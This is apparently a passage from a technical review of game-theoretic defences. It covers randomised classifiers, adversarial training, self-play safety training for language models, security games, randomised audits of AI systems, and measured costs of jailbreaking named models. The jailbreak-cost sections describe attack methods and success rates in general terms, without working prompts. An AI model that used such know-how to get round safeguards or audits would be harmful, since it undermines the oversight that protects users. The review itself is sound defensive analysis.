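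With three or more labels, a fixed rule can do worse than a randomised one. Suppose there are three equally common inputs, each with a different label, and the attacker can make any two of them look identical, but not all three. At each point where two inputs can meet, a fixed rule must choose one of their labels, so it can fully protect at most one input and gets at least 2/3 wrong. A rule that chooses between the two labels by a fair coin toss gets 1/2 wrong on average. This can't happen with two labels, because two of any three inputs then share a label and the rule doesn't have to choose between them.

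Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, study such conflicts for discrete data distributions. They identify three structural conditions that are necessary for randomising to help, and construct cases where randomising significantly reduces the lowest possible error.

A defender who wants consistent answers can also draw the random numbers once, in advance, and take a majority vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that the number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of changes available to the attacker. If a randomised classifier is right at least 75% of the time on every altered version of an input, a standard probability bound shows that a vote over *t* fixed draws has at most an $e^{-t/8}$ chance of being wrong on any particular version. With 148 draws, the chance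 that the vote is wrong on any of a million versions is below 1%, and 258 draws give the same guarantee for a trillion.

This doesn't work for the coin toss between F and G, which classifies an edited message correctly only half the time. A majority vote over fixed tosses picks whichever filter came up more often, and the spammer gets past that filter every time.

### Attackers who pay for each attempt

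For two labels, Pinot and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a randomised classifier can beat any fixed one. The difference is that their attacker is penalised for each input altered, or for the size of the change. A successful attack scores 1, and altering an input subtracts a fraction λ of that.

They first prove that this game has no pure equilibrium, meaning a pair of non-random strategies from which neither side would want to switch. The attacker alters only inputs close enough to the classifier's boundary to cross it, since altering others would incur a penalty and gain nothing. This removes one class's inputs from a strip along the boundary, so the defender's best response is to assign that strip to the other class. That moves the boundary, which changes the attacker's best response.

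If attacks carry no penalty, there may be a pure equilibrium after all, though not a useful one. In the paper's example, the attacker pushes every input as far as possible towards the boundary, including inputs that can't cross it, and the defender can't improve by moving the boundary.

Pinot and colleagues' second theorem shows how a defender can improve on a fixed classifier. The defender works out the attacker's best response to that classifier, trains a second classifier as the best response to that attack, and chooses between the two at random. When the attacker is penalised for each input it alters, the mixture does better than the first classifier alone if the probability of choosing the first is above both λ and 1 − λ, but below 1.

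When edits cost money, randomising can reduce a spammer's profit by making them pay for failed edits too. Suppose a spammer has 100 messages, each worth 1 if it gets through, and editing a message costs 0.2. If the filter is randomised so that any edited message gets through half the time, the spammer pays for 100 edits, gets 50 messages through on average and makes a profit of 30. If the filter is a fixed rule that the spammer can beat on 50 of the messages, they edit only those 50 and make a profit of 40.

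The same amount of spam gets through in both cases. Pinot and colleagues count the attacker's costs as the defender's gain, so the mixture still scores better in their game. Less spam gets through if the chance of success drops below 0.2, because editing is then no longer worthwhile.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, asked how a defender should choose at random between two classifiers when an attacker can learn both from their past decisions. For a targeted attack, they assume the attacker finds an input that fools one classifier. If the defender uses the other, the attack succeeds only with probability 1 − Δ, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. The defender's best strategy is always to choose each classifier with probability 1/2, even if one is much less accurate than the other. The attacker then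 succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

Randomising between classifiers is usually a small improvement. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of inputs, so choosing between them by coin flip lowers the attacker's success rate from 100% to 95% at best. Less accurate classifiers can disagree more, which in this model makes them better against targeted attacks. Vorobeychik and Li call it unreasonable to choose poor classifiers for this reason, and treat the result as a limitation of considering only targeted attacks. They also note that an attacker who finds an input that fools both classifiers will always succeed, whatever the probability of using each one.

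In one analysis of indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs, the defender should usually use the more accurate classifier. In the simplest model, an attack on either classifier corrupts a fixed share of inputs whichever one the defender uses, so switching to the less accurate classifier only adds ordinary mistakes. But if the attacker always attacks the classifier that the defender uses more often, the defender may randomise to draw attacks towards the one that is harder to corrupt.

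### Adversarial training

To train a classifier for the worst case, the defender would ideally solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\eta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, η for the attacker's change and ε for the attack budget. Adversarial training approximates this in two alternating steps. The defender searches for the most damaging change to each training input, then updates the weights so that the network classifies the changed inputs correctly. The result is not a certificate, because the search may miss the worst change.

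It does help in tests. Pinot and colleagues compared an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and a random mixture of two networks. In the mixture, the first network was adversarially trained and the second learned from attacks on the first. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10, and for the mixture they are averages over its random choice:

| Classifier | No attack | Largest single change of 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Straight-line change of 0.8 (ℓ₂) |
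|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 83% | 42% | 35% |
| Mixture of two | 80% | 55% | 53% |

Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures differently and report a gain of just over one percentage point. Training two networks took about four times as long as standard adversarial training, and training four took about twelve times as long. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite later work by Dbouk and Shanbhag that found both training methods inadequate. The 13-point gain in the table was therefore measured only against the attacks that Pinot and colleagues tried, and a better attack might reduce it.

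The theory of mixed strategies is of only limited help in training. Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm that provably finds the best mixture of a fixed set of classifiers. With four classifiers and a loss between 0 and 1, their bound guarantees a mixture within one percentage point of the best after 160,000 rounds, if the defender solves the attacker's problem exactly in every round, which is usually NP-hard. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also allow the networks' weights to change. They prove that an idealised version of their method, running in continuous time, converges to an equilibrium, but the program they run takes discrete steps with a small number of networks.

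#### The wrong loss

Training needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, but the error on each example is either 0 or 1. Researchers therefore replace the error with a surrogate, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this removes all guarantees on robustness, because the attacker in training then maximises the surrogate instead of the error.

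Suppose an attacker must choose between two changes to an input that has ten possible labels. With the first, the network gives the correct label a probability of 11%, one other label 9% and the remaining eight 10% each. The answer is still right, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. With the second, the correct label gets 49% and a wrong one 51%. The answer is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy chooses the first change and misses the one that causes an error.

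Robey and colleagues give the attacker and defender different objectives. The attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong label beats the correct one, while the defender still minimises the cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The attack matches AutoAttack, a leading suite of attacks. Training against it gives about the same robustness as standard methods and avoids robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines as training continues. The attacker has to run a separate search for each wrong label, which means 999 searches per image on ImageNet.

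Cross-entropy, the surrogate loss, can still give a guarantee on the error rate. A network can only make an error if it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, and the cross-entropy is then at least 0.69. So if the true worst-case cross-entropy averages 0.1, the worst-case error rate is at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%. Once the average exceeds 0.69, the bound is above 100% and rules nothing out. The bound also needs the true maximum for each input. A search that stops at a weaker attack gives a lower average, which can't be used to bound the worst-case error rate.

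#### Going round in circles

Even with a perfect search at every step, alternating updates may never settle. In the game with F and G, the provider starts with F, the spammer switches to the edit that beats F, the provider switches to G, the spammer switches edits again, and the cycle repeats. Each filter is in use half the time, so the long-run average matches the equilibrium, but the spammer's next edit beats whichever filter the provider ends with.

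*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues) proves that this can happen even when a good fixed classifier exists. It studies linear classifiers with two labels and features that are independent once the label is known. A feature is non-robust if the attack budget is at least as large as the feature's average value for a class.

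Suppose a feature averages 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, and the attacker can shift it by 1. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.5 and 0.5. Retraining on the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original averages the other way, to 1.5 and −1.5, and retraining makes the weight positive again. If there are enough non-robust features, and the training objective penalises large weights strongly enough, the classifier never converges.

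The game nevertheless has an equilibrium with a unique classifier, which gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero. In equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature just far enough that its average is zero in both classes, so it carries no useful information. Alternating best responses don't lead to this equilibrium, because once a feature has a weight of zero, the attacker has no reason to prefer that shift to any other.

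In an experiment with artificial data, the adversarially trained classifier was always right on unaltered inputs but had a robust accuracy of zero. Linear classifiers have a simple remedy because there is an exact formula for the worst change, which is not the case for neural networks. The defender can put this formula into the training objective and minimise the result directly, which provably leads to zero weights on the non-robust features.

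This result is consistent with Pinot and colleagues' proof that there is no pure equilibrium, because their attacker is penalised for every change and doesn't make pointless ones, whereas the attacker in Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium keeps shifting features that the classifier ignores. The proof that training fails to converge assumes that the defender retrains fully after each attack. In practice, training usually makes a small update before searching for the next attack, so the theorem shows that convergence isn't guaranteed but doesn't show that neural networks always cycle.

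### Language models trained by self-play

Developers can train a language model's safeguards in a similar way. An attacker model writes prompts, a defender model answers them, and a judge model scores the answers so that the attacker and defender can both improve. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu and colleagues (2025) have a single model play both roles. According to their safety theorem, if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by switching strategy, the defender responds safely to any adversarial prompt.

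In a simple version of the argument, the loss is 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The defender can guarantee a loss of 0 by refusing every prompt, so the value of the game is 0. At equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching prompts, so every prompt the attacker can write must have a loss of 0.

This proof relies mainly on the defender's option to refuse. A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, so developers also reward helpful answers, which can weaken the guarantee. Suppose a helpful and harmless answer scores 1, a refusal scores 0 and a harmful answer scores −1, and the attacker wants the score to be low. The defender can still guarantee 0 by refusing, so at equilibrium every prompt has an average score of at least 0. But a prompt that produces harmful answers half the time and helpful ones the other half also averages 0. Because refusing scores better than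 giving harmful answers, equilibrium rules out this mix for prompts the attacker actually uses, but not for available prompts that the attacker doesn't use.

Training will at best come close to an equilibrium. If, under the simpler loss, neither side could improve its average result by more than 1 percentage point, the current loss is at most 1%, because the defender could refuse everything. No prompt then succeeds more than 2% of the time, because the attacker could switch to any prompt. That is a strong result for one try, but if a prompt succeeds 2% of the time and each answer is an independent draw, an attacker who sends it 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

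Even getting that close requires the two models to converge, and the F and G example shows that players who keep responding to each other's latest move may cycle instead. In many games, the average of all past strategies approaches an equilibrium, but the latest strategy does not. A developer could use the average by answering each prompt with a randomly chosen earlier version of the model, but that means storing many versions. Xie and colleagues reject methods that keep every past strategy as impractical for medium or larger datasets. If the developer releases only the final version, a guarantee for the average doesn't apply to it.

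The theorem also covers only prompts that the attacker model could switch to. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible 20-token suffixes. A language model may give almost all of them some tiny probability, but it is trained only on the prompts it samples. If it generates a particular successful prompt only once in a billion attempts, training will probably never include that prompt. The attacker model then seems to have no better option, even though a person using a different search method may find that prompt quickly.

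The training loss is the judge model's output. If the judge classifies a harmful answer as safe, the attacker gets no reward for the prompt and the defender has no incentive to change its answer, so the two can reach an equilibrium in which the defender still gives harmful answers. For any prompt, the probability of a harmful answer is at most the probability that the judge flags the answer as harmful plus the probability that the answer is harmful and the judge fails to flag it. A guarantee for every prompt therefore requires a bound on the probability of missed harm for every prompt. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judges it tested were unreliable under attack even on average.

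If all these conditions held exactly, no attack within the attacker model's reach would succeed. A measured success rate of even 1% on such prompts therefore means that training did not reach the equilibrium, or that the test used a different standard of harm from training. A rate of zero would not rule out success with other prompts.

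## Defences the attacker knows in advance

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. An army can change a key in minutes, while replacing a cipher that every unit uses may take years. Kerckhoffs' principle now covers defences in general, since an attacker can learn a design without a leak, for example by watching a patrol until its routine is clear.

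In a randomised defence, the odds are part of the design and the result of the draw serves as the secret key. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) states the usual assumption that the attacker learns the odds through surveillance but cannot see the draw.

Suppose one guard protects a warehouse and an office. A break-in causes a loss of 4 at the warehouse and 2 at the office, but no loss where the guard is. If the guard is at the warehouse with probability *p*, the average loss is 4(1 − *p*) from an attack on the warehouse and 2*p* from an attack on the office. Both equal 4/3 at *p* = 2/3, and any other value of *p* makes one of them larger. The defender can therefore publish *p* = 2/3 and still lose no more than 4/3 per attack on average.

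An attacker who sees where the guard is will go to the other building. With the same odds, the loss is 4 one-third of the time and 2 the rest of the time, which averages 8/3. Against this attacker, the defender should always guard the warehouse and accept a loss of 2.

### Security games

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender spreads *m* guards over a list of targets and the attacker chooses one target to attack. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether it has a guard. A guard on that target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

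If each guard can cover any single target, the defender's whole strategy comes down to the probability $c_i$ of covering each target *i*. With 10 guards and 50 targets there are about 10 billion ways to place the guards, but only 50 of these probabilities. If the two sides have exactly opposite interests and an attack on target *i* costs $L_i$ without a guard and nothing with one, a linear program finds the best odds:

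$$\min_{c,\,v}\; v \quad\text{subject to}\quad (1-c_i)L_i \le v \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i c_i \le m, \qquad 0 \le c_i \le 1$$

The resulting *v* is a worst-case guarantee for a single attack, because it bounds the loss at every target. In the example, *v* is 4/3.

If the defender's and attacker's interests are not exactly opposite, the defender solves one linear program per target. Each program finds the best coverage for the defender among those that make that target the attacker's best choice, and the defender uses the best of these solutions. Gan and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. A successful attack on either costs the defender 1, but the attacker gains 3 from A and only 1 from B. The solution covers A 75% of the time and B 25%, which makes the attacker's expected gain 0.75 at both.

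By convention, the attacker breaks such ties in the defender's favour. A defender can also force the choice by moving one percentage point of coverage from A to B. The attacker then expects 0.78 from A and 0.74 from B, so they attack A, and the defender loses 0.26 on average.

The expected loss of 0.26 depends on the defender being right about what the attacker wants. An attacker who chooses B anyway succeeds 74% of the time. Covering each target half the time would limit the expected loss to 0.5 against any attacker. Using information about the attacker's preferences here lowers the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.26 if the information is right, but raises the worst-case loss from 0.5 to 0.74.

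A defender who knows what the attacker values can still misjudge how much risk the attacker will take. Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015), in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, construct a game in which two targets offer the attacker the same expected gain. The defender expects an attack on the harmless target and a gain of 0.2. An attacker who dislikes risk prefers the other target, where success is more likely but the reward is smaller. If the defender loses 1,000 when an attack there succeeds, the average loss is about 600, and the example also works with any larger loss. Qian and colleagues give an algorithm that protects against every degree of risk aversion. They also show that the attacker's attitude to risk doesn't matter in zero-sum games, where the defender's best plan already limits the loss at every target.

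### When the number of attacks is unknown

The guarantee of 4/3 in the guard example holds only if the attacker makes a single attack. An attacker who can hit both buildings at once causes a loss of 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 4 − 2*p*. At *p* = 2/3 this is 8/3, the same as for an attacker who can see the guard, because the unguarded building always gets hit in both cases. A defender who knew that both attacks were coming would always guard the warehouse and lose 2.

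A defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget can compare plans by their regret, which is how much more they lose than with the best plan for the true budget:

| Chance that the guard is at the warehouse | Loss from one attack | Loss from two attacks | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 8/3 | 2/3 |
| 5/6 | 5/3 | 7/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |

For *p* between 2/3 and 1, the regret is 2*p* − 4/3 if there is one attack and 2 − 2*p* if there are two. The maximum regret is smallest when these are equal, at *p* = 5/6, where it is 1/3.

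A plan can have the least regret without having the lowest bound on the loss. Always guarding the warehouse limits the loss to 2 whether there are one or two attacks, while the least-regret plan limits it only to 7/3. The least-regret plan does better if there is just one attack. A defender who could estimate the chance of a second attack would not need this compromise. If that chance is below one half, it is best to guard the warehouse with probability 2/3, and if it is above one half, it is best to guard it always.

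The same calculation works for longer lists of budgets and defences. Kouam, Rass and colleagues (2026), in *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography*, use it for an organisation that chooses among eight cryptographic algorithms without knowing how much computation the attacker can afford. For each possible budget *k*, they first compute $V^*(k)$, the best expected payoff the defender could get if they knew *k*. They then solve

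$$\min_{p,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad V^*(k) - \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i(k) \le t \text{ for every } k$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of using algorithm *i* and $\ell_i(k)$ is its payoff against an attacker with budget *k*. Further constraints cap memory, delay and the share of each family of algorithms. (The paper's definition of regret has its sign reversed, but the linear program is right.) With five possible budgets, the results follow the same pattern as the guard example:

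| Plan | Payoff at the smallest budget | Payoff at the largest budget | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the smallest budget | 70.2 | 15.0 | 4.2 |
| Least regret | 66.9 | 15.8 | 3.3 |
| Best for the largest budget | 43.9 | 19.1 | 26.3 |

Planning for the strongest attacker gives the best guarantee, 19.1, but gives up a great deal if the attacker turns out to be weak.

Choosing an algorithm at random hides nothing from an attacker who sees which one the defender is using before choosing an attack. If the defender knew the attacker's budget, there would be no reason to randomise unless a constraint prevented using the best algorithm every time. When the budget is unknown, randomising can also serve as a hedge, because an algorithm that does badly against one budget may do well against another.

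This particular mixture is unsuitable for deployment. Many of the inputs are Kouam and colleagues' own estimates, and the mixture gives 40% of the probability to SHA-256, a hash function, which cannot encrypt a message. The paper also miscounts the work needed for combined attacks. It measures each attack by the exponent of its number of operations, so an attack that needs $2^{12}$ operations counts as 12, and it adds these exponents when the attacker combines attacks. Two attacks of $2^{12}$ operations take $2^{13}$ together, but the program counts them as $2^{24}$. This makes attackers look much weaker than they are.

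If the game repeats, the defender can adjust the odds as attacks come in. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) proves that expected regret then grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. The bound on average regret per round is therefore ten times lower after 10,000 rounds than after 100.

### When it matters whether the attacker is watching

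Some attackers don't conduct surveillance, or can't because the guards are in plain clothes. The two sides then choose without seeing each other's strategy, and the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium. By the minimax theorem, the defender in a zero-sum game does equally well whether or not the attacker sees the defender's strategy, but real security games are usually not zero-sum.

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues prove in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that a defender's best randomized strategy against an attacker who can observe it, called the Stackelberg strategy, is also a Nash equilibrium strategy if two conditions hold. The attacker must attack only one target, and any guard who can cover a group of targets must also be able to cover any subset of them. A defender who is unsure whether the attacker is watching can then use the Stackelberg strategy either way. Having several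 equilibria does no harm, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

The proof shows that, under these conditions, if the attacker can observe the defender's strategy, the defender's best strategy also minimises the attacker's maximum expected gain. Korzhyk and colleagues show that the strategies that minimise this maximum are exactly the defender's Nash equilibrium strategies.

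Police checkpoints and dog patrols at an airport meet the second condition because each covers one place at a time. Air marshals don't, because they have to fly complete tours that return to where they started. A marshal could in principle travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but would then have to do nothing if that flight were hijacked, and the attacker would have to believe the marshal would not act.

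One of the paper's examples has four targets, which a single guard can cover only in fixed pairs. The attacker is interested only in targets 1 and 2, which form a pair. The defender can tolerate an attack on target 1 but badly wants to avoid one on target 2. If the guard covers this pair more than half the time, the attacker prefers target 2. A defender whose strategy is observed therefore covers the pair exactly half the time, spends the rest on the other targets, and gets a payoff of 9.5. If the attacker can't observe the strategy, covering the pair less often doesn't influence the attacker's choice, so at equilibrium the guard always covers it. The attacker then chooses target 2, and the defender's payoff is −2.

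Such cases seem to be uncommon when there is only one attack. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When guards had to cover fixed groups of two or three targets, the Stackelberg strategy generally failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and the share fell to zero as the number of available groups grew. Failures were much more common with two or three simultaneous attacks.

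Another of their examples shows why several attacks make a difference. There are three sites, one guard and two attacks:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's loss with a guard | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Defender's loss without a guard | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Attacker's gain with a guard | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker's gain without a guard | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The defender mainly wants to keep the attacker away from site 1, where a guard does little good once an attack has begun. If the attacker is watching, the defender covers site 1 two-thirds of the time and the others one-sixth each. This makes site 1 just unattractive enough that the attacker hits the other two instead, and the defender loses 5. If the attacker isn't watching, the guard can't influence where the attacker strikes. At equilibrium the guard is never at site 1, the attacker always hits it, and the defender loses 12.5.

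A defender who uses the first plan when the attacker does not observe it does even worse. If the attacker assumes the equilibrium plan and hits site 1 and one of the others, the average loss is 12.8, more than twice the loss when the attacker knows the defence.

A guarantee proved against an informed attacker also holds against an ignorant one if it covers every attack in a stated set. This rule does not apply to the loss of 5, which assumes the attack that a well-informed attacker would choose. In this game, that figure is wrong for any attacker who chooses differently.

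### Patrols at airports and ports

Since 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport have used ARMOR, a program based on these games, to decide when to set up checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and where to send bomb-sniffing dogs. The US Federal Air Marshals Service uses a similar program, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a third, GUARDS, which the Transportation Security Administration was testing for possible use at more than 400 airports.

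The US Coast Guard has used security games to plan patrols. Bo An, Fernando Ordóñez and colleagues described its system in 2013. The system uses a quantal response model, in which attackers are more likely to choose targets that benefit them more, but don't always choose the best one. This may describe human attackers more realistically than a model in which they always choose the best target, but a plan based on it has no worst-case guarantee unless someone also computes the loss at every target.

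Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) say in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million, citing two benefit-cost analyses from 2020, one with applications to the Coast Guard. That figure supports the claim that the programs were worth their cost, but it is much weaker evidence that the bounds on loss were correct, because the bounds depend on estimates of what each target is worth and what attackers want.

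Attacks are also too rare to test the bounds directly. If an airport would average one attack every 20 years without the patrols, it has a 78% chance of going five years without an attack even if the patrols do nothing.

### Attackers who hide what they want

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's preferences can try to learn them by varying the coverage and watching which targets the attacker chooses. Gan and colleagues point out that the attacker can influence what the defender learns. In their game, the attacker gains 3 from target A and 1 from target B. Suppose the attacker acts as though both were worth 1. The defender then learns to cover each target half the time. The attacker chooses A, which is consistent with the act, and gains 1.5 on average instead of 0.75. The defender's loss rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

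Half-and-half is also what the defender would have chosen with no information about the attacker. More generally, Gan and colleagues prove that if the attacker can imitate any preferences that rank success above failure, it is always optimal for them to lead the defender to the maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case guarantee. The defender then gains nothing by trying to learn the attacker's preferences.

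As long as the attacker keeps up the pretence, the defender never does worse than the maximin guarantee. But an attacker could pretend to care mostly about A, wait for the defender to cover it 74% of the time, and then attack B, which raises the defender's loss on that occasion to 0.74. Gan and colleagues leave out such switches, arguing that the defender would notice them. That is reasonable for poachers, who come back every week, but less so for someone planning a single large attack.

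Their remedy is a policy that fixes in advance how the defender will respond to whatever they learn. Suppose there are only two possible kinds of attacker, one who values A at 3 and B at 1, and one who values both at 1. The defender announces the following:

- If the attacker behaves like the first kind, cover A 74% of the time and B 26%.
- If the attacker behaves like the second kind, cover A 50% of the time and B 49%.

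An attacker of the first kind can gain 0.78 by being honest. To pass as the second kind, they have to attack B, because B now has slightly less coverage, and they gain only 0.51. They therefore do better by being honest, and the defender loses 0.26 instead of 0.5.

Gan and colleagues introduce the idea with a simpler rule, under which the defender takes one percentage point of coverage away from B regardless of what it has learned. This removes the reason to lie. But an honest attacker of the first kind then faces coverage of 75% and 24%, prefers B, and causes the defender a loss of 0.76, which is more than the deception caused.

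For any finite list of possible attackers, the paper gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy, which is the one that preserves the largest share, in the worst case, of the payoff the defender would get against an honest attacker. The attacker's best response to this policy is always to be honest. In randomly generated games, ignoring deception reduced the defender's payoff very little unless the list included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposite to the defender's. Imitating that attacker was so effective that the defender's loss became large, but the best policy sometimes recovered nearly all of it.

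### Defenders who mislead attackers

Gan and colleagues' policy still works if the attacker knows it, unlike a defence proposed in May 2026. In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a language model whose attackers can disguise a harmful request in many ways, and a defender who can guard against only some of them. If the attacker always finds the weakest spot, the defender has to spread the effort evenly, and each additional disguise weakens the defence at every spot. Wu and colleagues suggest showing the attacker a false weak spot and concentrating the defence there.

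Suppose a harmful request can be disguised in ten ways, and the defender has enough effort to block five of them completely. If the defender spreads the effort evenly, each disguise is blocked half the time, so the attacker succeeds 50% of the time. The defender could instead use a decoy, blocking one disguise completely while making it look like the weak spot, and spread the remaining effort over the other nine, so that each is blocked 44% of the time. An attacker who is fooled by the decoy always fails, but one who sees through it succeeds 56% of the time.

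In this example the decoy will probably help, because it lowers the average success rate if the attacker falls for it more than a tenth of the time. But it worsens the worst-case guarantee against an attacker who knows the defence, from 50% to 56%. Wu and colleagues call their defence provably optimal, but their proof assumes an attacker who always goes to the decoy. They also report large drops in the success of an attack they built themselves. That attack first measures where the defence seems weakest and then concentrates there, so a decoy should fool it. An attacker who checks whether the answers are useful might discover the decoy, and could then tell others.

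### Sharing out the oversight of AI systems

In February 2026 Kim and colleagues proposed using security games to allocate the limited time of people and models that check AI systems. They suggest three uses: choosing which human feedback to audit before training on it, deciding how many reviewers to assign to areas such as medicine or coding, and choosing which model should handle which task. The paper contains no experiments.

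There is a good case for randomised audits, since anyone who learns a fixed schedule can avoid it. Specifying the targets and payoffs in the game between auditor and attacker is harder. An airport has a list of terminals, but there is no agreed list of the ways a language model can fail. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the payoffs are often unknown and can shift quickly. A guarantee for the listed targets would not cover a failure that nobody had listed.

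They also argue that assuming the attacker can observe the audit policy is conservative, so a policy that withstands partial leaks is likely to hold up in milder conditions. This is true if the policy limits the loss from every attack, but it can fail if the policy relies on steering the attacker away from the most sensitive targets, as the game with three sites shows. Korzhyk and colleagues' reassuring result about observation also covers only a single attack, whereas someone who corrupts training data is likely to tamper with many examples at once.

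## Attackers who weigh cost and defenders who repair

The proofs so far assume that the attacker has a fixed budget and the defence doesn't change. Many real attackers instead keep spending as long as they expect to gain more than they spend, and many defenders fix the weaknesses they find. The outcome then depends on how the cost of an attack compares with its payoff and how long each weakness stays open.

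### The price of a jailbreak in computation

Tests of language models usually give the attacker a number of tries and report the success rate. But some tries take far more compute than others. One step of a gradient search, which uses the model's weights to improve an attack, runs the model more than a hundred times, while trying a ready-made template runs it once.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computation an attack uses by counting arithmetic operations. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens, so a model with seven billion parameters needs about 3.5 trillion operations (3.5 TFLOPs) for 250 tokens. The total includes the operations of the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and a judge model that checks whether the attack worked.

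The attacker gets up to ten steps for each harmful request and stops at the first success. After each number of steps, one can plot the share of requests that have succeeded against the average computation spent on a request so far. This is the risk-compute curve. The table gives the point at which it reaches 50%, in TFLOPs, for 200 harmful requests:

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting by another model | Templates |
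|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, after its first stage of fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

The last column matters most here because an attacker who can choose between attacks will use the cheapest one. Gradient search costs 20 times as much against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, but the cheapest attack costs only 2.8 times as much. Qwen3's extra safety training slightly raised the cost of the cheapest attack, even though it made gradient search succeed where it had previously failed. Tulu 3's later training halved the cost of the cheapest attack.

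Even the last column gives only an upper bound on the computation an attacker needs, since somebody may find a more efficient method. The amount also depends on the request. For the Qwen3 model with safety training, reaching 50% with templates took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

The absolute figures call for caution because they are inconsistent. The judge has eight billion parameters and processes about 2,000 tokens at a time, which takes around 30 TFLOPs by the paper's own formula. That is more than the 23 TFLOPs reported for the entire template attack on the 7-billion-parameter model, so either the lengths or the totals must be wrong. Gradient search on that model would still use the most compute of any attack, because most of its compute goes to running the target. An attacker who reads the answers themselves doesn't need a judge.

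In any case, the amounts are tiny. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed at most about an hour on one graphics processor to run templates or rewriting on all 200 requests, or about 18 seconds per request. If the processor rents for $2 an hour, each request costs at most about one cent.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested small open models and tried no attacks designed around a particular defence. Ten steps is very few for a gradient search, so "not reached" doesn't mean that the model would withstand a hundred. They also didn't test defences that do extra computation after seeing the input.

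### The price in dollars

Attackers of commercial models pay by the token and usually can't see the weights. The *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what it costs to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on at least 75% of harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. In July 2026, the estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak and put the cost above $14,200.

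The estimate assumes an attacker who draws candidates at random from a pool of more than 100 million combinations of known techniques. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on about a hundred requests. Without the eight-request check, finding a jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 would cost $719 instead of $102.

The attacker's skill matters even more. Of 1,000 random candidates, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 candidates that an experienced tester put together, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 were for Gemini. The expert's candidates were 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely to work on Gemini, so an expert could expect to spend far less than $58, not counting their time.

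The $14,200 figure is based on 1,000 random draws with no successes. If more than about 0.3% of the pool worked, the testers would probably have found at least one success. The result doesn't cover techniques outside the pool, and the testers didn't try any method that adjusts its attack to the model's replies. The figure is therefore a statistical lower bound for one way of searching, and the cheapest attack could cost much less.

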